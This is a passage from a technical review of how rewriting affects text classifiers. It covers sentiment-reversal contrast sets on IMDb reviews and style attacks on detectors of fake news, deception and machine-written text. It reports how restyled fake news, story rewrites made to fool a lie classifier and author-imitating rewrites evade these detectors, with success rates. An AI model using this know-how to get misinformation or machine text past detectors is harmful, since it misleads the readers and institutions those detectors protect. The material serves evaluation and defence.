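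Even that 4-point difference may be due to chance. Suppose the classifier fails on both versions of 11 complaints, on only the polite version of 14, and on only the plain version of 8. The 11 shared failures don't show whether tone matters. If politeness made no difference, each of the other 22 complaints would be equally likely to fail in either version, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29% of the time. A test with 150 texts can detect a large effect of tone but not one of this size.

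The control works only if the polite and plain rewrites differ in little besides tone. If the polite versions replace half the words and the plain ones replace a tenth, the comparison mixes tone with the amount of rewriting, so the tester should match the two sets on how many words they share with the originals. The tester should also apply the same filters and human checks to both sets and allow the same number of tries per text. Even a plain paraphrase can change the style, because a language model may add phrasing typical of its own output. If the target classifier's answers vary from run to run, the tester should also run it twice on the unchanged texts to see how many answers change without rewriting.

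## Contrast sets that reverse the sentiment of a text

Only rewrites that change the correct label can show whether a classifier changes its prediction when it should. Much of the evidence comes from IMDb film reviews, because two groups of people have separately reversed the sentiment of the same 488 reviews.

### Reversals by experts

Gardner and colleagues had three annotators edit these reviews and 100 others. Editing and checking took about 70 hours, or seven minutes per review. The annotators changed as little as possible while keeping each review coherent. One reviewer had been "extremely tolerant" of a film and felt "quite sick by the end". In the edited version, the reviewer is "extremely amused" and feels "quite happy", but still mentions that the film got a bad review in the newspaper.

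BERT classified 93.8% of the original reviews correctly but only 84.2% of those edited to reverse their sentiment. To check whether the edited reviews were harder to understand, the researchers classified at least 100 pairs themselves, with nobody judging their own edits. They scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. BERT was about as accurate as people on the original reviews but about ten points less accurate on the edited ones.

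BERT's contrast consistency was 77.8%. If its errors on the two versions were independent, the figure would be 0.938 × 0.842, or 79.0%, so there is no sign of the clustering that appeared on BoolQ. The published figure is slightly too low to be possible. With error rates of 6.2% and 15.8%, BERT must have got both versions right in at least 78.0% of pairs, even if it never got both wrong. The three numbers may come from slightly different runs or samples, but they imply that BERT got both versions wrong in almost no pairs.

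The two versions of each text have opposite labels, so a classifier that gets exactly one of them right has given both the same label. BERT did this for about 22% of the pairs. In roughly 16% of the pairs, it classified the original correctly but gave the rewrite the same label, an error that Chen and colleagues call obstinacy.

### Reversals by crowd workers

Kaushik and colleagues had already collected reversals of the same reviews, and of about 2,000 others, from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Two workers edited each review. They had to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and picked one at random for each review.

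Many edits inserted or replaced an adjective, so that a "captivating" thriller became a "mind numbing" one. Others kept the words of praise but reversed their meaning. "Fantastic" became "supposed to be fantastic", and quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic", followed by "who are they kidding?", made a compliment sarcastic. Workers also added whole phrases, weakened compliments ("only slightly more intriguing"), described the same fact from a different perspective, and changed ratings, such as from 3 stars to 8. There was rarely one obvious way to reverse a review. When two workers edited the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed, and the overlap was even smaller in long reviews.

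The researchers then trained classifiers on either 1,707 original reviews or their revised versions, and tested them on both versions of the 488 reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the classifiers. The support vector machine (SVM) adds up a weight for each word, and the Bi-LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes the words in order.

| Classifier | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on revised | Trained on revised, tested on revised | Trained on revised, tested on originals |
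|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 | 51.0 | 91.2 | 58.3 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 89.1 | 62.5 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 80.4 |

On the revised reviews, an SVM trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because it had learned from a lot of other text in which the same accidental patterns didn't hold. Training on more original reviews helped only partly. With 19,000 of them, the SVM reached 60.9% on the revised reviews and BERT 88.3%, while Naive Bayes, another classifier that relies on word counts, fell from 47.3% to 42.8%.

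The experts' edits seem harder for classifiers than the crowd's. Gardner and colleagues used the same BERT set-up and got 84.2% on their own versions of the reviews. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) reports that a RoBERTa classifier scored 92.1% on the crowd's versions and 86.9% on the experts'. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) reports 83.8% and 81.4% respectively for DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The crowd may have relied more on stock words. When workers made a review positive, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good" and "best". The SVM also did better when trained and tested on revised reviews (91.2%) than when trained and tested on originals (80.0%), so the sentiment of the revised reviews must be easier to detect from individual words.

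### What the weights on "horror" and "romantic" reveal

A linear classifier such as the SVM is easy to inspect because each word has one weight. Kaushik and colleagues found "romantic" among the strongest signs of a positive review and "horror" among the strongest signs of a negative one. The classifier had learned a shortcut, since naming the horror genre doesn't make a review negative.

Such shortcuts help explain why classifiers trained on the original reviews failed on the revised ones, and vice versa. Suppose that "horror" occurs in 60 negative reviews and 40 positive ones. A worker who reverses the sentiment of these reviews has no reason to change the word, so it ends up in 60 positive and 40 negative reviews. A classifier trained on the originals learns to associate the word with negative reviews, while one trained on the revisions learns the opposite, so the word misleads each classifier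 on the other's test. When the two collections are combined, the word occurs 100 times with each label and no longer helps predict the sentiment.

To measure how well the unedited words predict sentiment, the researchers removed from the training reviews every passage that the workers had edited, leaving text that fits either verdict. Trained on this text, the SVM, Naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM still classified 58% to 60% of the original test reviews correctly. BERT scored 49%, no better than guessing. A gain of eight to ten points over guessing seems too small to explain the SVM's whole fall from 80% to 51%. Edits that word counts can't capture, such as sarcasm, probably contributed too.

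Some words on the list are weak evidence of a shortcut. Kaushik and colleagues also include "even", "cannot" and "minutes", and write that workers never edited such words because they have no bearing on sentiment. But "even" is one of the words workers most often removed from negative reviews. It is often part of a complaint, as in "not even funny", so a classifier that gives it a negative weight may be responding partly to the complaint itself.

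### Whether a program can make the edits

The work takes seven minutes per review, so there is a strong incentive to automate it. Gardner and colleagues object that a program that can change a text's correct label must more or less be able to do the task already. If the editing program judges sentiment no better than the target classifier, its labels will be least reliable on difficult texts, where the test matters most.

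A program could avoid this problem by making only changes it is sure of, such as replacing "great" with "terrible". The test would then contain only easy reversals, and none that take a grasp of irony, like "supposed to be fantastic". The objection also depends on the model being tested. A large language model may judge sentiment well enough to write a test for BERT but not for a model as good as itself. If people labeled whatever the program writes, its mistakes would not spoil the test, but they would waste more of people's time the more often its edits failed to reverse the sentiment.

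Early sentiment transfer did badly. Delete, retrieve and generate, for example, had a success rate of 29%. Howard and colleagues tried to do better by generating new sentences instead of making small edits. They used two versions of the language model GPT-2, one trained further on positive sentences and the other on negative ones. To reverse a negative sentence, the positive version writes a new one that must contain the original's main concepts, such as "movie" and "plot devices". It starts with either the original's first word or its longest neutral opening. In one successful rewrite, a game that the writer "can't wait to buy" became one the writer "can't recommend".

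CORE, Dixit and colleagues' system, searches about eight million sentences from other reviews for ones that express the opposite sentiment about something similar. It passes words from these sentences to GPT-3, along with four worked examples and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prompted five Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to find the important words in film review sentences and change them. The table shows how often people judged that each method had reversed the sentiment. Its first two rows are older systems that Howard and colleagues tested for comparison.

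| Editing method | Texts checked | Sentiment reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or replacing sentiment words | 50 | 24% |
| Substituting antonyms | 50 | 28% |
| GPT-2 with required concepts, from the first word | 50 | 40% |
| GPT-2 with required concepts, from a neutral opening | 50 | 46% |
| GPT-3 with retrieved words | 100 | 59% |
| Prompted Qwen and Llama models | 45 per model and prompting method | 42–73% |

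The samples are small, and the standards differ because Howard and colleagues counted ungrammatical sentences as failures. Still, no method comes close to the crowd workers. The researchers rejected only 2% of their revisions. Larger models were not consistently better in the 2025 study, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the lowest rate of all with one of the two prompting methods. Today's best models would probably do better than any of these.

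Other models usually failed to detect the problem. People judged 42% of that Llama model's edits successful, while the model itself labeled about 86% successful. (The published table lists only the gaps between the human and model figures. Each gap must be the human figure minus the model's, because some rates would otherwise exceed 100%.) The human figures also need caution, because people accepted all 450 of the study's edits of SNLI sentence pairs, which is hard to reconcile with their only moderate agreement (kappa 0.55).

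For *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, the researchers considered using a classifier to check Gemini's edited SNLI pairs, but decided against it because the pairs they read by hand were consistently good. But SNLI may be an easier case than film reviews, because one short change is often enough to make a sentence contradict another. An IMDb review averages 233 words and may express its verdict in many places, all of which the editor has to find.

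### Incomplete reversals

An editor that misses some of those places produces a text that expresses both sentiments. One negative review in the study by Dixit and colleagues advised against watching a film "unless you like such a low class torture". GPT-3, working without retrieved words, rewrote this as a recommendation to watch the film "unless you don't like such a high class torture". Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026) give a shorter example in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, in which a "nice and smooth" trackpad becomes "poor and smooth".

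Rafiuddin and colleagues study a stricter task: reversing the sentiment towards one aspect of a product without changing it towards the others. In "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull", an edit that praises the screen should not also criticise the battery. When they only prompted a model, the sentiment towards the other aspects stayed the same in 64% of the edits. Their own system finds the phrase that expresses the opinion, rewrites only that phrase, and discards edits that fail a series of checks. It preserved the sentiment towards the other aspects in 91% of the edits that remained, and reduced contradictions from 14.6% to 4.6%. A model measured the sentiment, so human readers might judge some of the edits differently.

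Incomplete reversals do more damage to a test than their number suggests. Let *v* be the share of edits that truly reverse the sentiment, and suppose that the others keep the original label. If a classifier's true accuracy is *a* on both kinds, its measured accuracy is

*va* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *v*) + (2*v* − 1)*a*

With CORE's *v* = 0.59, a classifier that is 90% accurate scores 57.2% and one that is 80% accurate scores 55.4%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to less than two. With *v* = 0.46, the best rate that Howard and colleagues achieved, the more accurate classifier scores lower, at 46.8% against 47.6%.

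Wrong labels can make a faulty test look difficult. A RoBERTa classifier trained on Yelp scored about 80% on the original sentences that Howard and colleagues used, but 56.8% on the edits that began with a neutral opening. It scored 67.5% on the experts' contrast set, which made that set appear much easier. Howard and colleagues recognised that wrong labels could explain the low score and concluded that their edits were useful for training but not reliable as a test.

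### Edits that leave traces

An edit can reverse a text's sentiment completely and still be recognisable as an edit. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from crowdworkers' revisions, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dixit and colleagues found that several words in the crowdworkers' revisions were linked to one label much more strongly than chance would explain, and that CORE's edits contained fewer such words. But CORE achieved this by changing far more of the text. On a scale where 0 means identical text, its edits were 0.51 away from the originals, compared with 0.16 for the crowdworkers' revisions.

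Substituting words leaves cruder traces. The antonym system that Howard and colleagues tested produced phrases such as "racism was best". Its sentences had an average perplexity of 65.6, compared with 19.3 for those written by the crowd, which means they were much less predictable to a language model. The GPT-2 edits scored 12.7, and unusually predictable wording can also be a trace.

If a tester reverses only negative reviews, every edited text is positive, and a classifier that has learned to recognise traces of editing can use them to predict the label. Editing equal numbers in each direction, as Kaushik and colleagues did, prevents this. The edited texts may still be unfamiliar to the classifier, which could then fail for reasons unrelated to sentiment. The human scores on the expert set don't rule this out, because people can easily understand a slightly odd sentence. A suitable control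 would be to have the same editor make changes of similar size that don't change the sentiment. If BERT also lost ten points on those texts, a failure to follow the reversals would no longer be the best explanation for its drop on the reversed reviews.

### Filtering with the classifier under test

Keeping only the reversals that change the target classifier's answer is an unreliable way to remove failed ones. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents MiCE, a system that uses this change as its test of success. MiCE blanks out the words that most influence the classifier and has a language model fill the gaps to suit the opposite label. It searches for the smallest set of blanks that works, stopping when the classifier's answer changes. On 5,000 IMDb reviews, it changed the answer every time, editing about 17% of the words.

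Ross and colleagues built MiCE to explain a classifier's answers, and it does that well. In one glowing review, changing the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 was enough to make the answer negative. Ratings were also among the words that the smallest edits changed unusually often, which suggests that the classifier relied heavily on them. These edits would be useless as a contrast set because the assumed label is always the one that the classifier has just given, so its accuracy is 100% by construction. If readers still consider the review with the new rating positive, it is an adversarial example and doesn't belong in a contrast set at all.

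Filtering by the target classifier's answers causes the same problem when the edits come from another source. Suppose a program edits 1,000 reviews and reverses the sentiment of 800. The classifier labels 680 of those 800 correctly, an accuracy of 85%, and also gives the new label to 20 of the 200 failed edits. If a tester keeps only the edits that received the new label, the classifier gets a perfect score on the remaining 700 texts. The filter has removed the 120 errors that the test was supposed to find and kept 20 failed edits with the wrong label. Keeping only the edits that did not change the classifier's answer is no better, because it leaves the 120 real errors and 180 failed edits, on which the classifier scores zero.

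Systems such as *iFlip* (2026), in which language models repeatedly revise their edits in response to feedback, would introduce this bias if the feedback came from the target classifier. Without feedback, a language model may be unreliable at writing its own test. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found this when it asked models for small changes that would alter their own answers. It used inputs so simple that it could collect a model's answer to every possible one.

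Wang and colleagues found that models from another family, with no training on the dataset, came closest to people's judgments of which edits had worked. Classifiers trained on the dataset agreed least with people, even though they were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts. Even the best models were off by 23 percentage points on average, so people still have to check the labels. Gardner and colleagues allow using a model only on a handful of early edits, to decide which kinds of change are worth the annotators' time.

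## Detectors of fake news, deception and machine-written text

A fake news detector may be right to rely on style, because hoaxes tend to be more sensational than ordinary reporting. This differs from a sentiment classifier that relies on politeness, which has no bearing on whether the food was cold. If 60% of fake articles and 10% of real ones have a sensational headline, then in a collection with equal numbers of each, six out of seven articles with such a headline are fake. A detector that ignored headlines would lose useful evidence. But that evidence is only useful while people who write fake news keep to their usual style, and a language model can change that style in seconds.

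Restyled articles test a detector on news whose style no longer predicts whether it is true, or predicts the opposite. A large drop in accuracy shows that the detector is easy to evade, or that it would flag accurate reports written in a lurid style. It doesn't show that the detector does badly on ordinary news. The same applies to classifiers that detect lies or machine-written text, for which style may be most of the available evidence.

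### Fake news in the style of CNN

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. GPT-3.5 rewrote each article once, without feedback from the detectors, so the test is closer to an average case than StyleAdv's fifty tries. It is still a harsh test, because the style of every rewritten article suggests the wrong label.

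The articles came from three collections, each half real and half fake. PolitiFact has 450 articles about politics, GossipCop has 7,916 about celebrities, and LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) has 7,500. The fake articles in LUN are satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The researchers tested 13 detectors on a fifth of each collection. The table gives the range of losses within each group in F1 points (from 0 to 100, averaged over the two labels).

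| Detectors | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four designed for fake news | 8.7–15.3 | 2.9–5.9 | 13.1–25.0 |
| Six language models trained on the task, such as BERT | 10.1–13.3 | 2.6–5.5 | 20.7–31.8 |
| Three prompted language models without such training | 20.7–29.9 | 9.1–27.8 | 11.4–38.3 |

Later researchers usually cite the largest loss, 38.3 points, which occurred when the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 71.0 to 32.6 on LUN. That is slightly below the 33.3 that a detector would score by giving every article the same label. The trained language models lost far less on GossipCop, dropping 3 to 6 points from about 74, so the maximum is a poor guide to their performance there.

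Wu and colleagues suggest that LUN makes detectors more likely to rely on style, because its satire, hoaxes and propaganda are each written in a distinctive way. Its training and test sets also have no publishers in common, so a detector can't use what it has learned about a particular outlet. This may explain why the trained detectors' performance fell so much on LUN, but not why Llama 2's fell, since Llama 2 wasn't trained on LUN.

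The choice of tabloid mattered much more than the choice of reputable outlet. RoBERTa scored 52.5 on LUN with the original pairing of CNN and the National Enquirer. Replacing CNN with the New York Times barely changed the score (53.6), but replacing the National Enquirer with The Sun, a British tabloid, raised it to 68.3. The tests with the two tabloids differ only in their real articles. Unless imitating The Sun made real articles easier to recognise, rewriting real news as an Enquirer story must account for at least half of RoBERTa's 30-point loss.

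Those rewrites also have the most doubtful labels. If GPT-3.5 added an invented scandal to a real article while imitating a tabloid, "fake" would be a reasonable answer. Wu and colleagues checked content only for rewrites in an objective tone, which they made to train their own detector, SheepDog. GPT-3.5 extracted the main claim from one version of an article and judged whether the other version supported it, which it did in 86% to 89% of cases. Even these rewrites could alter a claim. One article described photos of Malia Obama smoking marijuana, but the objective version said she was "allegedly" smoking it. Nobody reported a similar check of the tabloid versions.

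### Wrong answers given with confidence

A detector can pass an article to a human reviewer when it is unsure, but its confident errors give no warning. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) examined this problem in fake news detectors, using the same rewritten articles. Three language models (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 billion each) classified each article as real or fake without having been trained on the task. The table gives their accuracy on the original articles and on the most damaging of the four combinations of publishers.

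| Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 74.4% → 33.3% | 59.6% → 32.8% | 86.9% → 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 76.7% → 32.2% | 62.3% → 31.4% | 88.7% → 40.7% |
| Mistral | 74.4% → 36.7% | 58.5% → 35.7% | 77.3% → 40.3% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and all nine results are further below that than chance would explain, even on PolitiFact, which has only 90 test articles. Averaged over the four combinations, accuracy was between 36% and 53%.

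To compare accuracy with confidence, Singh and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten groups by how confident the model was. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *n* is the total. If a model is 90% confident in all its answers but only 60% of them are right, the error is 0.30. Llama's error on the original LUN articles was only 0.016. On the rewritten ones, it averaged 0.335.

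The researchers also used a technique called the logit lens to trace how the answers formed. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the logit lens converts the state after each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama and Mistral, which have 32 layers, the answer to an original article emerged at around layer 22. Confidence then rose above accuracy before the last layers lowered it. With rewritten articles, accuracy stalled at or below 50% while confidence in the upper layers stayed near 0.95.

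The models' final answers must usually have been less confident than that. Average confidence can't exceed average accuracy by more than the calibration error, so Llama's average confidence on rewritten LUN articles was at most 0.82 (0.486 + 0.335), compared with about 0.87 on the originals. Its confidence fell by at least a few points while its accuracy fell by 38 points, so a reviewer who saw only the confidence would have had little reason to worry.

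Most of the damage seems to come from sensational writing. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues used real and fake articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in the same four tones. Objective and neutral versions changed the calibration error by between −0.03 and +0.10, while sensational and emotional versions raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. The models' accuracy on these emotive versions was 58% to 83% of their accuracy on the originals. All the rewrites came from GPT-3.5, whose sensational prose may be unusually uniform, so sensational text from another writer might do less damage.

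Singh and colleagues name two gaps in their evidence. They didn't report results separately for real and fake articles, so readers can't tell whether the models were fooled by fakes that resembled CNN stories, by real news that resembled tabloid stories, or by both. They also didn't test the models on another task, such as identifying the topic, using the same rewrites. If the models did equally badly at that, the rewrites would be hard to process, and the failure would have little to do with judging truth.

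The low accuracy itself narrows the possibilities. Let *r* be the share of real articles that a model labels fake, and *q* the share of fake articles that it labels fake. When the test is balanced and every answer is either "real" or "fake", accuracy is ((1 − *r*) + *q*)/2, so

*r* − *q* = 1 − 2 × accuracy

Llama's accuracy on LUN was 37.1%, which means it labelled real articles fake 26 percentage points more often than fake ones. If the text had merely confused the model or made everything look fake, accuracy would have moved towards 50%. Unfamiliar wording could still contribute if the tabloid imitations were less familiar to Llama than the CNN ones and it labelled unfamiliar text fake, which is why the second task is needed.

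All these detectors are old or small, and far stronger models exist as of December 2026. The results are a poor guide to how well those models would judge restyled news, especially if they can look up the facts.

### Real news that sounds fake

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite PolitiFact and GossipCop articles with positive, negative or neutral sentiment, under instructions not to change any facts. They then counted how the answers of Llama 3.1, again with 8 billion parameters, changed for real and fake articles separately. These percentages for GossipCop are calculated from their counts.

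| Version | Real articles labelled fake | Fake articles labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 34% |
| Neutral | 20% | 25% |
| Positive | 51% | 55% |
| Negative | 54% | 64% |

Any emotional tone made Llama much more likely to answer "fake", whether or not the article was fake, while neutral wording made it more likely to accept an article. The researchers had expected it to associate positive news with truth and negative news with falsehood.

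Combining two rows shows how accuracy can fall below 50%. If the real articles are negative and the fake ones neutral, Llama correctly classifies 46% of the real ones and 25% of the fake ones, an accuracy of about 35%. That is close to the 33% Singh and colleagues found for Llama 3 with publisher styles. Most of the drop comes from the real articles, where false alarms rise by 34 percentage points, while the share of fakes that Llama catches falls by 8. The two studies used different rewrites and slightly different models, so the match could be partly luck. The same calculation for PolitiFact gives 53%, well above what Singh and colleagues found there.

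The studies also disagree about neutral rewrites. Singh and colleagues found them almost harmless, but in the other study they cut Llama 3.1's accuracy on PolitiFact from 74% to 62%. The model caught 16 of the 45 fake articles instead of 22, and flagged 5 real ones instead of none. This disagreement may not mean much, because there were so few articles and the two studies used different sets.

After training on the original GossipCop articles, RoBERTa lost only 3 points when GPT-3.5 imitated publishers, but 16 in the sentiment test, where Tahmasebi and colleagues made the real articles negative and the fake ones positive. A detector can withstand one change of style and fail on another, so the small loss under publisher imitation was not evidence that RoBERTa judges celebrity news by its content.

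Some of those 16 points may not be errors, because a real article is no longer entirely real if rewriting changes its facts. An expert on misinformation compared 30 rewritten PolitiFact articles with their originals, ten for each sentiment. The expert found no changed facts in the neutral versions but found some in three of the ten negative ones, mostly because the model had altered quotations. Ten articles are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the detectors seemed to do worst on negative versions of real news.

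### Making lies sound true and truths sound false

Rewriting can also fool a lie detector in two directions, by making true stories look deceptive or deceptive stories look true. Pfründer and colleagues had people and Llama 3.3 rewrite personal stories to fool a ModernBERT classifier that was 78% accurate on ordinary stories. They used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, and each attacker saw the classifier's answer after every attempt. Only Llama's success rate differed sharply between the two directions.

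As a generic paraphrase control, the researchers also had Llama reword the stories once without telling it anything about deception. The table gives the share of stories whose classification changed.

| Rewriter | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten tries | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, up to ten tries | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, first try | 53.8% | 0.0% |
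| Llama, one plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

Llama's first try is the fair comparison for the plain paraphrase, since both allow a single attempt. Rewording alone would have accounted for about two thirds of Llama's first-try success with lies, and the instruction to sound truthful added 18 percentage points. Someone who asked Llama only to tidy up an invented story would have had about a one in three chance of getting it past this classifier.

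This classifier probably associates Llama's ordinary way of writing with truth, since the plain paraphrase flipped the classifier's label for 35% of lies but less than 1% of truths. A less likely explanation is that the researchers chose stories with unusually high confidence scores. Extreme scores tend to become less extreme when anything about a text changes, but this should affect truths and lies about equally. When people attacked the classifier, they made opposite changes for the two goals. For example, they added sensory and contextual detail to lies and removed it from truths, whereas Llama added it to both.

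Llama was better than people at making invented stories pass as true, but human rewriting did more to weaken the classifier's overall ability to separate true stories from invented ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one true and one invented story, the classifier gave the true story the higher truth score 77% of the time after Llama's rewriting and 59% after human rewriting. It labelled nearly all of Llama's rewrites true, but the true stories still tended to score higher, so a stricter threshold would have caught some of the invented ones again. A stricter threshold would do little against the human rewrites, which made some stories look more true and others less.

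The human results depend on a correction for validity. Independent judges found that the human rewrites matched summaries of the original stories less well than the originals did, so the researchers removed the 70 worst of 293. They removed none of Llama's rewrites for this reason, although they had already dropped 52 of its 330 attempts for shortening a story too much. The study targeted only one classifier, so the results may reflect that classifier's weaknesses. Llama 3.3 was the most successful of three openly available models in a preliminary comparison, but current models are far stronger. Its 4.2% therefore doesn't show that language models in general are unable to make the truth sound false.

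### A commercial detector of machine-written text

Someone can in principle check the facts in fake news. But the content of "Red wine goes well with beef" doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote it, so a detector of machine-written text has to rely on how the text is written. Rewriting also complicates the labels, because a person's text rewritten by a language model could arguably take either one. A machine-written text is still machine-written after such a rewrite.

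*Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026) tested a publicly available detector from the writing-software company QuillBot, which scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated, from 0% to 100%. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 991 machine-written answers to everyday questions about topics such as cooking and budgeting. With each answer, they included a writing sample from one of 55 named authors and asked for a version in that author's style. The median score fell from 100% to 0%, and the mean from 67.9% to 11.2%.

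The detector was unreliable even before the rewriting, since 269 of the original answers scored below 20%. Leaving out low-scoring answers doesn't change the result much: 71% of the 699 answers that had scored at least 50% fell below 10% after rewriting.

The fall is large, but it can't be put down to style alone, for four reasons:

- The rewrites were about four times as long as the originals, with a median of 428 words instead of 92. Among the rewrites, length had no relation to the score, but nearly all of them were longer than their originals.
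- Some copied phrases from the author's sample, which a person had written. Where more than a fifth of a rewrite's five-word sequences came from the sample, the mean score was 1.5%. Where less than a twentieth did, it was 15.2%, so copying can't account for most of the fall.
- Nobody measured whether the rewrites kept the meaning, and many turned a short answer into a personal essay.
- The researchers had no generic rewrite for comparison, so they can't say what would have happened if Gemini had reworded the answers without imitating anyone.

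They also changed the prompt during the study and did not record which version of Gemini they used. The result is best read as an observation that this detector's scores can fall sharply after rewriting.

The missing generic rewrite could matter a great deal. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (Alsadhan, 2026), a BERT classifier was trained to distinguish short posts by people from posts by six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It recognised 95% of the machine-written posts, but only 34% after QuillBot's paraphrasing tool had reworded them on its standard setting, with no style to imitate. The share of human posts that it labelled human fell much less, from 97% to 88%. The posts were only about 17 words long and the detector was different, so these figures can't be subtracted from Ameen and colleagues' results. But they show that plain rewording is sometimes enough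 to hide most machine-written text from a classifier that wasn't trained on reworded text.

### Formal prose and false accusations

Rewriting machine-written text doesn't always help it pass as human. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite machine-written texts three times, with instructions to make them sound more human. A RoBERTa-based detector still flagged 95% of them.

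The same detector also flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts. A classifier that labels most formal prose "machine" will catch nearly all formal machine-written text, reworded or not, so its high detection rate is weak evidence that it recognises machine writing. The researchers concluded that the detector responds mainly to formality, partly because its internal representations grouped formal human text with machine text and separated both from casual Reddit posts.

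Part of the problem may be the detector's threshold. According to the researchers' results by type of text, the detector almost always gave machine-written abstracts higher scores than human ones. If so, a separate threshold for abstracts could have avoided most of the false alarms. The researchers tried a much stricter threshold, which removed the false alarms but missed 98.8% of the machine-written text. They found no single threshold that worked well everywhere.

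They also propose that the rewrites stayed detectable because their verbs were more varied. The share of a text's verbs that were distinct rose from 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.57 in human writing. But the rewrites contained only 18 verbs on average, while the original machine texts had 50 and the human texts 62. Shorter texts repeat fewer words, so the shortening could account for much of the rise.

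The formality explanation fits one pattern in the QuillBot results. For six of the 55 authors, the rewrites still scored above 50% on average, and most of them write explanatory prose about science, politics or ideas. Ameen and colleagues suggest that the detector may treat measured explanatory prose as machine-written, whoever wrote it. They could have tested this by submitting the authors' own writing, but they didn't. If they are right, students and researchers who write formally are more likely to be falsely accused than people who write casually.

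A change of style may also lower a text's machine-likeness score on one detector and raise it on another. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* kept the model and the task the same and changed only the wording of the instructions. The resulting Russian texts scored as less machine-like on three measures and more machine-like on a fourth. A fall in one detector's score is therefore not evidence that a text has become more human in any general sense.

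### Traces that survive rewriting

Detectors can also use more precise measures of style than formality. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026; first posted in 2025) tests StyleDetect, which represents a text's style as a vector. Its underlying model learned to give texts by the same author similar vectors, whatever their subject. StyleDetect compares a new text with 100 examples of machine writing and flags it if the styles are similar.

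The table compares the style-based detector with three others. Two of them, FastDetectGPT and Binoculars, measure how predictable the words are. The third has the same 100 examples as the style-based detector but compares meaning instead of style. The machine-written texts are Reddit comments by GPT-4o-mini and smaller Mistral and Llama models. Each figure is the percentage of random pairs in which the detector scored the machine-written text higher than the human one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

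| Rewriting | FastDetectGPT | Binoculars | Meaning | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 79 | 73 | 98 |
| Plain paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 59 | 68 | 75 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini imitating an author | 69 | 74 | 73 | 98 |
| TinyStyler, a style transfer system | 89 | 92 | 69 | 87 |

The second and third rows give the comparison missing from the QuillBot study, though with different detectors. GPT-4o-mini hid the text from FastDetectGPT and Binoculars less well when asked to imitate a particular person than when asked for a plain paraphrase. Neither request affected StyleDetect, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini's output kept recognisable features of its own style even when it imitated someone else. TinyStyler disrupted those features but made the text easier for FastDetectGPT and Binoculars to detect.

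StyleDetect's examples give it an advantage over FastDetectGPT and Binoculars, but they can't fully explain its better results, because the detector that compared meaning had the same examples and did much worse. Rivera Soto and colleagues report that StyleDetect still worked when its examples came from language models other than the one being tested. However, the models they tested are well behind the best of December 2026, which may imitate people more closely.

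The style trace can be removed. The researchers built a stronger rewriting system, and none of the nine detectors they tried could reliably recognise its output from a single text. Automatic scores suggested that the system mostly kept the meaning (0.85, where identical texts score 1), but the researchers didn't report a check by human readers.

Detection became possible again when the researchers averaged a detector's scores over several texts from the same source. Five blog posts were enough, but the system's output was still hard to detect with dozens of Reddit comments, the kind of text they had trained it on. A school that has kept a student's earlier essays, or a website with a user's full history, could average scores this way, but an editor who receives one anonymous article could not.

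## Why classifiers come to rely on style

Detectors of fake news and machine-written text use style because it is evidence for the label. It is harder to see why a sentiment classifier would give weight to politeness when the cold food already determines the label. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, using a linear model small enough to work through by hand.

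### One number for content and one for style

Each text in the model has just two features, its content *x*₁ and its style *x*₂. For restaurant reviews, *x*₁ could measure how favourable the facts are and *x*₂ how polite the wording is. A hidden quantity *z* affects both. For example, expensive restaurants might serve better food and also attract politer customers. The label *y*, here a sentiment score, depends on the content alone:

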